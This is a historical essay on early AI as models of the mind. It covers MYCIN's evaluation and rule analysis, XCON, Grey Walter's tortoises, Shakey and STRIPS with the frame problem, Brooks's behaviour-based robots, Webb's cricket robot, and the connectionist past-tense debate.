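The exact certainty factors in MYCIN's rules had little effect on its advice. In 1979 William Clancey and Greg Cooper reran ten cases after rounding the factors to coarser scales. The original scale had 1,000 intervals. With only five, MYCIN recommended the same treatment in all ten cases, and with three it changed one recommendation. Even with two intervals, so that every positive factor became 0, 0.5 or 1, seven recommendations stayed the same. One reason is probably that a single drug works against many organisms. This was useful for anyone who wanted reliable advice,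 but it also means that the quality of the advice is poor evidence that doctors hold beliefs of the strengths MYCIN calculated. *Probabilistic Interpretation for MYCIN's Certainty Factors* later showed that the original definition of the factors was inconsistent with the formulas for combining them, even though MYCIN had performed well.

### A blinded comparison with specialists

An early evaluation of MYCIN was hard to interpret because the judges knew which advice came from the program, and because specialists disagreed about the best treatment. Yu, Fagan and colleagues reported a better test in *An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice* (1979). A physician who did not know MYCIN's methods chose ten difficult cases of meningitis, an infection of the membranes around the brain. MYCIN, five infectious-disease specialists on Stanford's faculty, a research fellow, a junior hospital doctor and a medical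 student each prescribed treatment from the same written summaries. The researchers also included the treatment that each patient had actually received.

Eight specialists from other institutions then judged all ten prescriptions for every case. They did not know who had written each one, or that one of the prescribers was a program.

| Prescriber | Ratings of "acceptable" (out of 80) | Cases in which most judges accepted the treatment (out of 10) | Cases in which the treatment missed a treatable organism |
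|---|---|---|---|
| MYCIN | 65% | 7 | 0 |
| Highest-rated Stanford specialist | 62.5% | 5 | 1 |
| Research fellow | 60% | 5 | 1 |
| Doctors who treated the patients | 57.5% | 7 | 0 |
| Lowest-rated Stanford specialist | 42.5% | 3 | 0 |
| Junior hospital doctor | 45% | 3 | 1 |
| Medical student | 30% | 1 | 3 |

The five Stanford specialists averaged 55.5%. MYCIN received only two more acceptable ratings than the best of them, 52 to 50, across ten cases, so the test is better evidence that MYCIN was as good as the specialists than that it was superior. The low scores partly reflect how much experts disagree. In one case MYCIN prescribed penicillin, as four of the judges had, but the other four rated this unacceptable because they would have added a second drug.

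MYCIN never missed a treatable organism, and it did this without prescribing extra drugs. The doctors who treated the patients never missed one either, but they prescribed two or three drugs in eight of the cases, and in six of those one drug or none would have been enough.

Colby had also concealed from his judges which responses came from a program, but he asked the psychiatrists how much PARRY resembled a patient, while Yu and colleagues asked only whether a prescription was acceptable. In explaining the result, they pointed out that MYCIN never "forgot" a rare disease once someone had entered it. This was an advantage in MYCIN but would have been a defect in EPAM, which was meant to model human memory.

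### Teaching from the rules

Clancey wanted to use the rules for teaching. He reasoned that if they contained what specialists knew, a tutoring program could pass that knowledge on to medical students. He built one, called GUIDON, and found that the rules left out much of what a student needs. In *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring* (Clancey, 1983), he analysed what was missing.

MYCIN's rules did not always include the reasons behind them. One rule barred MYCIN from prescribing the antibiotic tetracycline to children under eight. The drug builds up in growing bones and permanently blackens the teeth, but the rule mentioned neither fact. A doctor who knows the reason can break the rule when the infection threatens the child's life, but MYCIN had no basis for making that exception.

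The rules also did not state why their conditions were there. A rule about alcoholism and meningitis applied only to patients over 17. The age limit was there to stop MYCIN from asking whether a small child drank, but a student could easily mistake it for medical evidence. MYCIN also had no entry stating that *E. coli* is a bacterium.

The most serious gap was in strategy. Doctors form a few hypotheses and choose questions to help decide between them. MYCIN did work from general questions to specific ones, such as whether there was an infection before whether it was bacterial, but within each step it tried every relevant rule in the order people had entered them. In one consultation its questions covered, in turn, brain surgery, crowded housing, alcoholism, infection in hospital, two other illnesses, removal of the spleen and burns. This order did not affect the final advice, so the team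 had no need to improve it, but a student who copied it would learn a poor way to question a patient. Clancey concluded that MYCIN's lack of similarity to human reasoning severely limited its value for teaching problem solving.

He and Reed Letsinger therefore reorganised the rules into a new program, NEOMYCIN, which kept medical facts separate from diagnostic strategy. One of its strategic rules was to pursue any unusual causes of a suspected disease. A separate classification of diseases listed those causes, so the same strategy could be used for other diseases. NEOMYCIN also kept a changing list of hypotheses and asked broad questions first. Before asking about a low white blood cell count, for instance, it asked whether anything had weakened the patient's resistance to infection, as a physician would. The work took many hours of discussion with the people who had written the rules, because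 nobody had recorded why each condition was in them.

MYCIN lacked both the reasons behind its rules and a strategy for choosing questions, but the missing strategy is stronger evidence against it as a model of doctors. When Clancey asked physicians to justify rules they followed, they often could not, or answered so slowly that they were plainly not reporting steps they normally took. An expert may go straight from "the patient is under eight" to "don't prescribe tetracycline" without thinking of the reason. But doctors do choose what to ask next, and MYCIN mostly did not. NEOMYCIN made specific predictions about which questions doctors would ask, which a psychologist could compare with records of real consultations. As with Anderson's algebra tutors, teaching gave programmers a practical reason to care about the steps as well as the answer.

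### XCON and the commercial boom

MYCIN never went into routine use in hospitals. XCON, originally called R1, did the most to persuade companies that such systems were useful. John McDermott of Carnegie-Mellon University began it in 1978 for the Digital Equipment Corporation. Digital sold its VAX computers as collections of parts that customers could combine in many ways. An order might include a disk drive but not the cable to connect it, or more circuit boards than the cabinet could hold. XCON checked each order, added missing parts and worked out where everything should go. Digital began using it in 1980, and it eventually grew to thousands of rules.

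McDermott wrote XCON as a production system, the form that Newell and Simon had used to describe human thought. But Digital was paying for complete orders and fewer delays, so technicians' habits mattered to it only where they helped XCON get an order right. By the mid-1980s the company estimated that XCON saved it tens of millions of dollars a year.

Other companies bought tools for building their own expert systems. The Stanford group had shown how this could work by removing the rules about infections from MYCIN and keeping the program that applied them. Feigenbaum described an early product of this approach, PUFF, which diagnosed lung disease with 55 new rules. Building it took less than 50 hours of a specialist's time. On 150 new cases, its diagnoses agreed with an expert's between about 90% and 100% of the time, depending on the disease and on how close a match the researchers required.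 PUFF supports the knowledge claim better than DENDRAL does, because the method stayed the same while the knowledge changed. The approach also appealed to businesses, which could buy the method once and add their own staff's knowledge.

Success made the term "expert system" vague. In his 1984 *Foreword* to a book on the MYCIN experiments, Newell complained that it was coming to cover any system with a practical use, some vague connection to AI and "pretentions of success". Bobrow, Mittal and Stefik (1986), in *Expert Systems*, warned that the names "artificial intelligence" and "expert systems" were encouraging unrealistic expectations. According to Communications of the ACM's *Between the Booms*, the idea of automating a process with explicit rules survived the market's collapse as "business logic", a name that makes no reference to an expert's mind.

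### Were expert systems a theory of expertise?

The Stanford researchers had arguably changed the explanation of the mind rather than given up on explaining it. Newell and Simon had looked for general processes of thought, whereas Feigenbaum proposed that expertise consists mostly of a large stock of specialised, uncertain rules of thumb. Chase and Simon's experiments on chess players' memory support this general view of expertise. Feigenbaum also wrote that DENDRAL had begun partly as a study of how scientists do, or should, arrive at hypotheses.

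The objection is right about the broad claim but much less convincing about the programs. The Stanford group also built Meta-DENDRAL, which worked out new rules of mass spectrometry from data, including some for molecules that chemists had not fully analysed. Experts judged the rules excellent, and a chemistry journal published them. No chemist had been using these rules, so they could not describe how chemists thought. In *Methods for Generating Explanations*, Scott, Clancey and colleagues wrote that a system that gives advice from rules "need not be a psychological model".

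Newell wrote in his foreword that an AI system that performs well and breaks new ground has already justified its construction, so its builders can put off working out what it teaches, or never do so. He thought this judgment "too harsh by half", since later builders learn from earlier systems, and he praised the MYCIN team for studying their own program so closely. The best example is Clancey's work, which began with the discovery that a program could match specialists and still be a poor guide to their reasoning.

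As a student on the project, Clancey carried around a printout of the rules labelled "What Mycin Knows", but later decided that "Our representations of what Drs. Shortliffe, Blum, and Yu know" would have been more accurate. Even to test the rules as a theory of what those three doctors knew, researchers would have needed a different test from the one in 1979. They would have had to compare MYCIN's answers with the doctors' own, case by case, and check whether it made the same mistakes.

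## Robots as models: from Grey Walter's tortoises to Brooks's insects

A doctor typed in the facts MYCIN used, and other people carried out the treatment. A robot has to collect its own information through sensors and then act on it. Some researchers treated this as an engineering problem, while others built robots to find out how animals do it. W. Grey Walter, a physiologist who studied the brain's electrical activity at the Burden Neurological Institute in Bristol, began building robots for the second purpose before AI had a name. In 1948 and 1949 he built two small wheeled machines at home, which he called tortoises and named Elmer and Elsie. Six more followed in 1951.

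### Two valves and four behaviours

Walter put the number of cells in a human brain at ten thousand million, far too many for anyone to copy. But in a passage Holland quotes in *The first biologically inspired robots*, he suspected that complex behaviour comes less from the number of cells than from the richness of their connections. Even two cells, A and B, allow seven modes: neither is active, only A is, only B is, both are but independently, A drives B, B drives A, or each drives the other. For 1,000 cells, he estimated about 10^300,000 possible arrangements. His figure is right if each cell may or may not drive each of the other 999, since that gives 2^999,000 patterns.

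Walter tested the idea with the smallest case. The robot described in *The Design of M. Speculatrix* (Walter, 1953) had two "nerve cells" (electronic valves that amplified a signal), two receptors and two motors. One receptor was a photocell that always pointed the same way as the single front wheel. The other was a switch that closed when something pushed the shell. One motor drove the wheel forward and the other steered it. The valves worked in series, so a moderate light affected the motors only after both had amplified the signal, while a bright light had a further effect after the first valve alone.

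| Situation | Driving motor | Steering motor | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| No light | half speed | full speed | wanders in loops |
| Moderate light | full speed | off | runs towards the light |
| Bright light | full speed | half speed | veers away |
| Shell touches something | alternates between half and full | alternates between full and half | pushes and turns until free |

In the dark, the front wheel kept turning round as it drove, so the photocell swept the whole room. When the photocell detected a light, the steering stopped and the tortoise moved in the direction the wheel was pointing. It usually drifted off course and lost the light. The steering then started again, and the next sweep left the tortoise better aimed. When the tortoise hit an obstacle, the switch connected the output of the second valve back to the input of the first. The valves then oscillated about once a second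 and stopped responding to light, so a lamp that would otherwise attract the tortoise could not hold it against a wall.

Walter started one tortoise midway between two equal lights, like the ass in the old philosophical puzzle that starves between two identical piles of hay. The rotating photocell reached one light before the other. The tortoise ran to that light, turned away when it became too bright, and went to the other. Walter called this free will, "in the sense of unpredictability". Each tortoise also had a headlamp that went out when the photocell detected a light. In front of a mirror, the lamp's reflection switched the lamp off, which removed the reflection and switched the lamp on again. The lamp flickered and the tortoise jigged. Here Walter went further, writing that a biologist who saw an animal do this would be justified in crediting it with self-recognition.

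Holland compared these claims with photographs in which the tortoises carried candles that traced their paths. The traces confirm that the tortoises explored, approached lights and found their way into a lighted hutch. The mirror photograph is less convincing. The candle was much brighter than the headlamp and stayed lit, and the path looks like an ordinary approach to a reflected light followed by bumps against the glass. Walter also designed the tortoises to return to the hutch and recharge when their batteries ran low, but Holland found no record of one completing the cycle. Walter admitted that most of them would "perish by the wayside" if left alone.

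The tortoises are good evidence that a few parts can produce varied, lifelike behaviour if the connections between them change with circumstances. This argument from sufficiency has the same weakness as the one for the Logic Theorist. Walter did not compare his machines with measurements of any particular animal, so they could not show which circuits animals use. If the mirror dance happened as he described, it supports a different conclusion from his. Two valves and a bulb can produce it, so a biologist who saw an animal dance this way could not infer that it recognised itself.

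Still, Walter was plainly building a model of an animal. He gave the tortoise only one photocell. He noted that a second would make it a better "self-directing missile", because it would keep more closely to its course, but a worse "animal", because it would no longer explore.

### Shakey and its planner

From 1966 to 1972, a team at the Stanford Research Institute (SRI) built a robot that worked out what to do before it moved. They called it Shakey because its camera shook when it rolled. According to *Shakey* (Kuipers, Feigenbaum and colleagues, 2017), SRI proposed the project to its sponsors as research on machines for reconnaissance, but Charles Rosen, the driving force behind it, wanted a test bed that would combine all the branches of AI. Nils Nilsson, a member of the team, told IEEE Spectrum that someone had imagined dropping the robot on a road in China to count tanks (*SRI's Pioneering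 Mobile Robot Shakey Honored as IEEE Milestone*).

Shakey was a cart about the size of a small refrigerator, with a television camera, a range finder and wire feelers. A large computer controlled it by radio. The computer held a model of Shakey's surroundings made up of logical statements, which recorded facts such as which room a box was in and which doors were clear. *Shakey the Robot* (Nilsson, 1984) lists 170 of these statements for one set of experiments.

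The planning program, STRIPS, combined means-ends analysis from GPS with theorem proving by computer (Fikes and Nilsson, 1971). Richard Fikes had absorbed the GPS tradition at Carnegie-Mellon before coming to SRI, where Nilsson's group worked on theorem proving. STRIPS first tried to prove from its model of the world that the goal was already true. If the proof failed, it treated the unfinished proof as the difference between the present state and the goal, and looked for an action whose effects would let the proof continue.

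Each action had a precondition, a list of facts to delete from the model and a list of facts to add:

| Action | Precondition | Delete | Add |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go from m to n | robot at m | robot at m | robot at n |
| Push box k from m to n | robot at m, box k at m | robot at m, box k at m | robot at n, box k at n |

In one of Fikes and Nilsson's examples, the robot is at a, boxes 1, 2 and 3 are at b, c and d, and the goal is to have all the boxes in one place. STRIPS can find a plan as follows:

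1. It fails to prove that the boxes are together. The proof would get further if box 2 were at b with box 1, and pushing box 2 to b would add that fact.
2. The robot can push box 2 only from c, where the box is. Being at c becomes a subgoal.
3. Going from a to c would achieve this subgoal, and the robot is at a, so the precondition holds. STRIPS updates its model to put the robot at c.
4. The push is now possible. STRIPS updates the model again, with the robot and box 2 at b.
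5. It returns to the original goal, finds that only box 3 is missing, and deals with it in the same way.

The finished plan has four actions. The model changes after each one.

| | Robot | Box 1 | Box 2 | Box 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | a | b | c | d |
| Go from a to c | c | b | c | d |
| Push box 2 from c to b | b | b | b | d |
| Go from b to d | d | b | b | d |
| Push box 3 from d to b | b | b | b | b |

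All this happens inside the computer. The robot moves only when the plan is complete.

### The frame problem

Most entries in that table are the same as the ones above them. A person would find it too obvious to mention that box 3 does not move when the robot goes to box 2, but a program that reasons purely by logic cannot take it for granted. In *STRIPS*, an earlier report on the planner, Nilsson and Fikes (1970) give an example from a system that their colleague Cordell Green had built. Green had to include a statement that an object stays where it is when the robot goes from one place to another. He needed similar statements for other actions and other kinds of fact, so 10 actions and 20 kinds of fact could require nearly 200 statements. After every step, the program might also have to prove again that box 3 was still at d.

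This is the frame problem, the difficulty of stating what an action leaves unchanged without listing all of it. In STRIPS, any fact not on an action's delete list stays in the model. This saved a great deal of work. Green's program could not solve the three-boxes problem, but STRIPS solved a more realistic version in 66 seconds, spending about three-quarters of that time proving theorems.

The rule works only if the lists are complete. Suppose a lamp stands on box 2. Pushing the box moves the lamp too, but the lists for pushing mention only the robot and the box, so the lamp stays at c in the model. The programmer can add a rule for lamps, but then has to foresee every other side effect. In *STRIPS, a retrospective*, Fikes and Nilsson (1993) called their own solution "vague and flawed" and wrote that many years passed before anyone made the ideas precise. Planning researchers still used the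 solution because it was good enough for many tasks.

### A psychological idea in an engineering project

Fikes and Nilsson reported how long STRIPS took and how many possibilities it searched, but they did not compare it with a person, as Newell and Simon had done with GPS. In 1993 they described their objective as "pragmatic", since they wanted an effective planner. When they did refer to human thinking, they used it as a source of ideas. The 1970 report suggested letting STRIPS put off a subproblem on the assumption that it could be solved later, and likened this to a person who says he won't worry about something until he gets to it. Newell thought this kind of casual introspection was typical of most researchers on the simulation side of AI.

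One of the plans shows how little the likeness to people mattered. The task was to turn on a light switch too high for the robot to reach. STRIPS had the robot go to a box, climb onto it, climb off again, push it to the switch, climb on once more and turn on the light. A psychologist would have asked whether people ever make that useless first climb. Fikes and Nilsson called the solution "interesting but non-optimal" and traced it to the way the program searched. (The real Shakey could not climb boxes at all.)

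The Shakey team cared much more about whether a plan would work in the real world. Nilsson describes an experiment that the team later carried out and filmed. Someone typed an instruction to block a doorway with box 2, and STRIPS made a plan that took Shakey through a room with unknown contents. The team then put an extra box in front of the door Shakey was supposed to use to leave that room. A program that analysed the camera's pictures detected the box and added it to Shakey's model of the world. STRIPS had stored its plan in a general form, with blanks for the rooms and doors, so the program that supervised the plan could fill them in with a different route. Shakey went round through another room and blocked the doorway.

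Shakey was therefore an engineering project that borrowed its search method from a theory of human thought. Its lasting contribution was also to engineering. Kuipers and colleagues trace a path-finding program on the Mars rover Curiosity to A*, a method Shakey's team invented to find the robot's shortest route.

### Robots without a plan

Shakey could see well enough to do this only because the team had prepared the rooms. They painted the boxes in plain, matt colours, put a dark strip along the bottom of the walls and kept the lighting even. They concluded that their first step towards a general ability to see was "very small indeed".

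Rodney Brooks of MIT thought the trouble lay in the design. In the 1980s he began to build robots that did not build a central model and plan from it. *Intelligence Without Representation* (Brooks, 1991) divides a robot's control system into activities that run in parallel, each with its own connection from sensors to motors. Brooks called this a subsumption architecture because a higher layer can override a lower one while the lower one keeps running.

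His first such robot, Allen, had three layers. How We Get To Next's *AI's Seismic Shift From Elephants To Ants* quotes his description from a 1990 paper, "Elephants Don't Play Chess". The lowest layer used sonar to keep Allen away from obstacles, including people who walked up to it. The second made it set off in a random direction about every ten seconds. The third made it look for distant places and head for them. The lowest layer was still steering Allen around obstacles such as chairs, so the third only had to check how far the robot had strayed and correct its heading.

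Genghis, a six-legged robot of the late 1980s that weighed about a kilogram, walked on the same principle. Brooks gave it no description of the ground and no program that calculated where each foot should go. Simple circuits did a small job each:

- When a leg is up, swing it forward.
- When one leg swings forward, move all the others back a little, which pushes the body forward.
- Lift the legs in a repeating order.

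Brooks's robot Genghis walked by combining simple reactions. Brooks then added layers that lifted a leg higher if it hit something, adjusted the legs on rough ground, and steered the robot towards a person's body heat. If he switched the later layers off, Genghis could still walk, though less well. Holland calls Walter's tortoises the first robots of this kind, because their behaviour also came from simple reactions that interrupted one another.

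### The world as its own model

Brooks argued from these robots that a robot can use the world itself as a complete and up-to-date model, by looking again whenever it needs to know something. It then doesn't have to rely on a stored model such as Shakey's, which is always incomplete and starts to go out of date as soon as someone moves a box. This removes much of the frame problem, because a robot that can see box 3 does not need to prove that the box has not moved.

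Brooks also thought AI researchers had skipped the hardest part of intelligence. A programmer who gives a planner the statement "box 2 is at c" has already decided what counts as a box, where it ends and which of its features matter. He rejected Newell and Simon's physical symbol system hypothesis as "fundamentally flawed". In *Intelligence Without Reason*, Brooks (1991) added that the design of ordinary computers had led researchers towards a model of thought quite unlike the intelligence of living things.

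Brooks proposed starting with simple creatures and building up. Evolution took far longer to produce animals that could sense and move about than to get from apes to people who could reason and write. Brooks inferred that reasoning must be fairly easy once a creature can sense and move. This is weak evidence, because a trait can take a long time to evolve for reasons other than difficulty, and one that appears late may have depended on a rare change. *Intelligence without reason* also makes a more modest claim, that studying the abilities people share with other animals may limit the possible theories of how human thought is organised. On that view, insect-like robots could still help explain people, though less directly than recording people as they solved problems.

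Genghis showed that a machine can walk over uneven ground without a map of it, which many roboticists had doubted, but it left open how far the method would extend. In a 1991 reply, the cognitive scientist David Kirsh agreed that people often let their surroundings guide them and that AI had neglected this. But he took Brooks to be claiming that about 97% of behaviour needs no representation, and he thought this left out a great deal. Looking again helps only if the thing that matters is visible. Someone who takes an umbrella on a sunny morning because of the forecast is responding to rain that has not fallen. Kirsh's own examples included guarding against future dangers, predicting what another person will do, and following a new recipe, all of which require something inside the person to stand for what is absent.

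*Intelligence without Representation* (2020), a historical review that shares its title with Brooks's paper, quotes his complaint that critics had misread him as wanting no representation at all. He objected to a single central description of the world, but accepted partial ones tied to particular activities. Toto, a robot that Maja Matarić built in his laboratory around 1990, supports both Brooks and Kirsh. As it followed the walls, it stored each landmark as a small active unit linked to its neighbours, and it could later return to a landmark it could not see. It had no central model of the kind Brooks opposed, but it did have something that stood for an absent place, as Kirsh said it must. Neither Genghis nor Toto could show whether such additions would ever lead to a robot that could follow a recipe.

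*Intelligence without Robots* criticized Brooks on different grounds. It argued that researchers could study complete agents in real environments by using software that worked inside operating systems and databases, where experiments were cheaper. This would suit researchers who wanted useful agents, but the software would have no body, so most of the comparison with animals would be lost.

Brooks also overstated the contrast between Shakey and his own robots. Shakey's routine for going through a door checked a list of conditions in order, carried out the action paired with the first true one, and started again from the top. The routine reacted to the current situation, and Shakey used a plan only to choose which routine to run. Later engineers combined fast reactions with planning. Brooks helped to found iRobot, which has sold millions of robot vacuum cleaners. In 2026 many of the most capable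 robots run on large neural networks that turn camera images and spoken or written instructions directly into movements. These networks are trained on demonstrations and simulated practice.

### Cog and the crickets

After his insect-like robots, Brooks and his colleagues at MIT began in 1993 to build Cog, a robot with a head, a torso and two arms, of roughly human proportions. They argued that human thought depends on having a human body and on growing up among people, so a machine meant to think like a person would need something similar. They based the order in which Cog learned its skills on infant development. To learn to point, for example, it first practised turning its eyes to a target, then corrected its arm by comparing where its hand had gone with where it was looking.

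Cog therefore revived the aim of explaining human intelligence, but it was modelled on infant development rather than on a transcript of a student thinking aloud. It never came close to the abilities of a small child, and its builders had combined so many features that its failures were not clear evidence against any one idea.

Barbara Webb, who began her work on robots at the University of Edinburgh in the early 1990s, asked a much narrower question: how does a female cricket walk towards the song of a male of her own species and ignore other songs? Webb proposed that one mechanism could both recognise the song and locate it, whereas the obvious explanation is that the brain first recognises the song by its rhythm and then works out where it is coming from. In her proposal, the cricket turns towards the ear whose nerve cell responds first, and that cell needs a short silence before it can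 signal the start of another burst of sound. When bursts come too fast, the gaps disappear and the cell gives no clear signal, while bursts that come too slowly give the cricket too few corrections to keep its course.

Webb built this mechanism into a small wheeled robot, with a circuit that copied the way sound reaches a cricket's eardrums from both outside and inside the body. The robot found a loudspeaker that played the song at the right rhythm, but did much worse when she made the rhythm faster or slower. When two loudspeakers played at once, it usually went to one of them, although she had given it no mechanism for choosing between them. Walter had reported that his tortoise did the same with the two lamps, but Webb could also play the same sounds to crickets and compare their behavior with the robot's.

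Webb's robot showed that a cricket could manage without a separate stage for recognising the song, but it didn't show that real crickets do. The mechanism made definite predictions about nerve cells, so biologists could check whether crickets use it. Berthold Hedwig and his colleagues at Cambridge later found that crickets do steer towards individual bursts of sound, much as Webb had proposed. But they also found a small circuit in the cricket's brain that responds only when the bursts come at the right intervals, so the animal does have a separate recogniser.

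## Learning the past tense: neural networks as a rival model of the mind

Webb's robot turned towards the right song although she had given it no rule for recognising songs. A few years earlier, some psychologists known as connectionists had made a similar but much more disputed proposal about human language. Connectionists model the mind with networks of simple units that learn by changing the strengths of their connections. The approach goes back to the 1950s, but it became a serious rival to symbolic AI in 1986, when David Rumelhart, James McClelland and their colleagues published the two volumes of *Parallel Distributed Processing*. Rogers and McClelland recall that the volumes addressed the failings of symbol processing, the dominant approach at the time.

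The most disputed chapter was about how children learn the past tense of English verbs. A symbolic architecture such as ACT or Soar could model a child who says "walked" as applying a stored rule that adds -ed. Rumelhart and McClelland's network learned to produce "walked" but contained no such rule.

### "Went", "goed", "went"

In *On Learning the Past Tenses of English Verbs*, Rumelhart and McClelland described three stages in how children learn the past tense. At first children use only a few past-tense forms, such as "came", "got", "gave", "looked", "needed", "took" and "went", most of them common, irregular and correct. Later the child knows many more verbs, mostly regular ones, and starts to say "goed" or "wented" after months of saying "went". Over several years the correct form returns. The child's accuracy on irregular verbs therefore falls and then rises again, a pattern psychologists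 call a U-shaped curve. The stages overlap, and one child may use the right form and two wrong ones in the same conversation.

Children who say "goed" cannot be copying adults, because adults do not say it. In 1958 the psychologist Jean Berko showed that children can also inflect words they have never heard. Many children who are told that a man knows how to "rick" will say that yesterday he "ricked". Linguists took both facts as good evidence that the child has worked out a rule.

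Rumelhart and McClelland replied that behaviour can follow a rule that isn't written down anywhere. They borrowed the example of a honeycomb, whose cells are regular because balls of wax press against one another. A rule can describe the pattern, although the wax contains no statement of that rule.

### How the network worked

The network received the sound of a verb's basic form and had to produce the sound of its past tense. It had 460 input units and 460 output units. Every input was connected to every output, making 211,600 connections, all of which started with a strength of zero.

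Rumelhart and McClelland had to represent the order of the sounds in a word with an unordered set of units that were either on or off. They split each word into overlapping groups of three. "Came" has three sounds, and its groups are start-k-a, k-a-m and a-m-end. By their count, English has about 35 sounds, which allows 42,875 groups of three, too many to give each its own unit. Each unit therefore stood for three features in a row, such as a consonant that blocks the mouth, then a vowel, then another such consonant. The group k-a-m turned on that unit and 15 others. Rumelhart and McClelland also turned on many similar units, so that what the network learned about one verb would carry over to similar-sounding verbs.

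To decide whether an output unit came on, the network added up the strengths (or weights) of its connections from the active inputs and subtracted the unit's threshold. If the result is x, the chance that the unit comes on is

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−x/T))

where T sets how random the units are. The network then compared its output with the correct past tense, unit by unit. If a unit was off and should have been on, the weights from all the active inputs went up by 1 and the threshold went down by 1. If a unit was on and should have been off, the changes went the other way. Here is one correction for a unit that stayed off by mistake, with three active inputs and T set to 1:

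| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Weights from the active inputs | 2, −1, 0 | 3, 0, 1 |
| Sum of the weights | 1 | 4 |
| Threshold | 3 | 2 |
| x | −2 | 2 |
| Chance of coming on | 12% | 88% |

Rumelhart and McClelland set T to 200 and used many more active inputs for each verb, so their network learned more gradually. Because all the verbs shared the same connections, a correction for "walk" could also change the answer for "go".

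Rumelhart and McClelland used a toy network with eight inputs and eight outputs to show how learning a rule can disrupt an exception. Each input pattern turned on one unit from 1 to 3, one from 4 to 6, and either 7 or 8. The rule was to repeat the first two and swap 7 and 8, so 2-5-8 became 2-5-7. The pattern 1-4-7 was an exception and stayed unchanged. They first trained the network on just these two patterns, 20 times each, and each output unit was right about 90% of the time. Then they trained it on all 18 possible patterns, 17 of which followed the rule. After ten rounds, the network was applying the rule to the exception too. After 40 it still got the exception wrong more than half the time, and after 500 it was nearly always right. The 17 regular patterns had pulled the shared weights towards the rule, and the corrections for the exception began to outweigh theirs only once the regular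 patterns were almost free of error.

### Ten verbs, then 420

The full simulation followed the same plan with 506 real verbs.

| Verbs | Irregular | Regular | How Rumelhart and McClelland used them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 very common | 8 | 2 | 10 rounds alone, then 190 with the next group |
| 410 fairly common | 76 | 334 | 190 rounds |
| 86 less common | 14 | 72 | testing only |

During the first ten rounds the network did equally well on regular and irregular verbs. When the 410 new verbs were added, it did worse on the common irregular ones. From about round 11 to round 30 it favoured forms like "gived" and "gaved" over "gave", and then the correct forms slowly recovered. By the end it made almost no errors on the 420 verbs.

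The network also matched some details of children's speech. Preschool children tend to leave verbs that end in t or d unchanged in the past tense, which is correct for some verbs, such as "hit", and the network came to do the same. Over the course of training, errors like "wented" also became more common relative to errors like "goed", as they do in children.

Rumelhart and McClelland tested the network on 86 verbs it had not been trained on. They let it generate any string of sounds and counted each one whose strength passed a set threshold. The correct form passed for 60 of the 72 regular verbs, and for 48 it was the only form that did. When the network added the regular ending, it used the version that suits the verb's last sound, as in "mapped", "browned" and "guarded". It produced both "wept" and "weeped" for "weep", and both "clung" and "clinged" for "cling". But no form passed the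 threshold for "jump", "pump" and four other verbs, and the network also produced "membled" for "mail" and "toureder" for "tour".

Rumelhart and McClelland thought people were unlikely to make the last two errors, but they pointed out that the young children in Berko's study gave the regular past tense of her invented verbs only 51% of the time. They also made untested predictions, for instance that speakers will sometimes mark the past twice, as in "dripted", mostly with verbs that end in p or k.

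### Pinker and Prince's objections

In 1988 Pinker and Prince published a book-length reply, *On Language and Connectionism*. They praised the model as far more precise than most theories of how children learn language, and so they set out to judge it as such a theory.

Pinker and Prince's best objection was about the dip. Regular verbs made up 20% of the network's first training set and 80% of its second, and the errors began at the switch. Rumelhart and McClelland had conceded that the change was too abrupt, but argued that a child's vocabulary grows explosively at some point and that most of the new verbs will be regular. Pinker and Prince checked this against records of four children's speech. About half of the verbs each child used were regular at every stage, with no rise before the child began to say things like "goed". Plurals were also evidence against the explanation. Very few English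 nouns have irregular plurals, so no child goes through a period in which irregular ones dominate. Yet a boy called Adam said "feet" nine times from the age of two before he first said "foots" at three.

Four children is a small sample, but the evidence bears directly on the assumption that produced the dip, and it makes the 1986 explanation hard to defend. Pinker and Prince suggested that a child who says "went" early on may not yet have connected it with "go". If so, the child has nothing to generalise from until they have linked verbs with their past forms.

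Other objections concerned the coding. The Australian language Oykangand has the words *albal*, "straight", and *albalbal*, "ramrod straight". The network could not tell them apart, because the extra syllable only repeats three-sound groups already in the shorter word, so both words have the same set of groups. Some English verbs sound the same but have different past tenses. People rang a bell, wrung out a cloth and ringed a city with troops, but a network that receives only the sounds of the basic forms has to treat the three verbs alike. The coding also made reversing a word, so that "brag" becomes "garb", as easy for the network to learn as copying it, though no known language forms words that way.

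Finally, Pinker and Prince counted 24 failures on the 72 new verbs, and called 20 of them serious. No adult, they wrote, is stumped by the past tense of "soak" or says "membled". Their count is harsher than necessary, since it includes 12 verbs for which the correct form also passed the threshold. For "mail", for example, the network proposed both "membled" and "mailed". Counting only the verbs with no acceptable answer gives 12 failures, or one in six, which is still a poor record for a model of an adult speaker after 190 rounds of training.

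The problem with *albal* counts only against one way of turning words into units, and someone could invent a better one. The evidence on children's vocabularies is a broader objection, because it counts against the model as an explanation of development however well the words are coded.

Pinker and Prince also sketched a learner that used rules. It would strengthen a rule each time a verb followed it and let rival rules compete, so it too could say "goed" for a while after learning "went". They did not offer it as a serious theory. The network had shown that a learner can produce the U-shaped curve without a stored rule, but as the sketch fairly suggests, a different mechanism may be sufficient too. Newell, Shaw and Simon's claim of sufficiency for the Logic Theorist is open to the same reply.

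### Replies and later networks

In a letter, Pinker and Prince denied that the critique was an argument that networks could never learn the past tense, as some readers had thought. They wrote that they were asking which theory is true of people, and that only evidence about what people learn, and how, could answer that question.

Connectionists soon built networks with a layer of units between input and output. In the early 1990s some of them trained such networks on a fixed set of invented verbs and still found dips in accuracy, though the dips were smaller and affected different irregular verbs at different times. This result answered part of the objection about the sudden switch. It may also be closer to what children do, since they do not start getting all their irregular verbs wrong at once.

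Pinker and his colleagues developed the view that people have a rule for regular verbs and a separate memory for irregular ones. In *Rules or Connections in Past-Tense Inflections*, McClelland and Patterson identified three predictions on which the two sides disagreed. If there is a separate rule, children should acquire it suddenly, it should apply to every verb regardless of sound or meaning, and brain damage should be able to destroy it while sparing the memory for irregular verbs. If a single network handles both kinds of verb, children should learn gradually, sound and meaning should have some influence, and brain damage should not separate regular from irregular verbs so cleanly. By then both sides were arguing over observations of people, which is how Newell and Simon had wanted theories of thinking to be tested.

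The next large step came in 2018, when *Recurrent Neural Networks in Linguistic Theory*, by Christo Kirov and Ryan Cotterell, applied a type of network that engineers had developed for language tasks such as translation. The network reads a verb one sound at a time, so it does not need three-sound groups. It learned both regular and irregular verbs and handled verbs it had not seen, with small dips in accuracy on individual irregular verbs as it learned. Kirov and Cotterell concluded that it removed many but not all of the 1988 objections.

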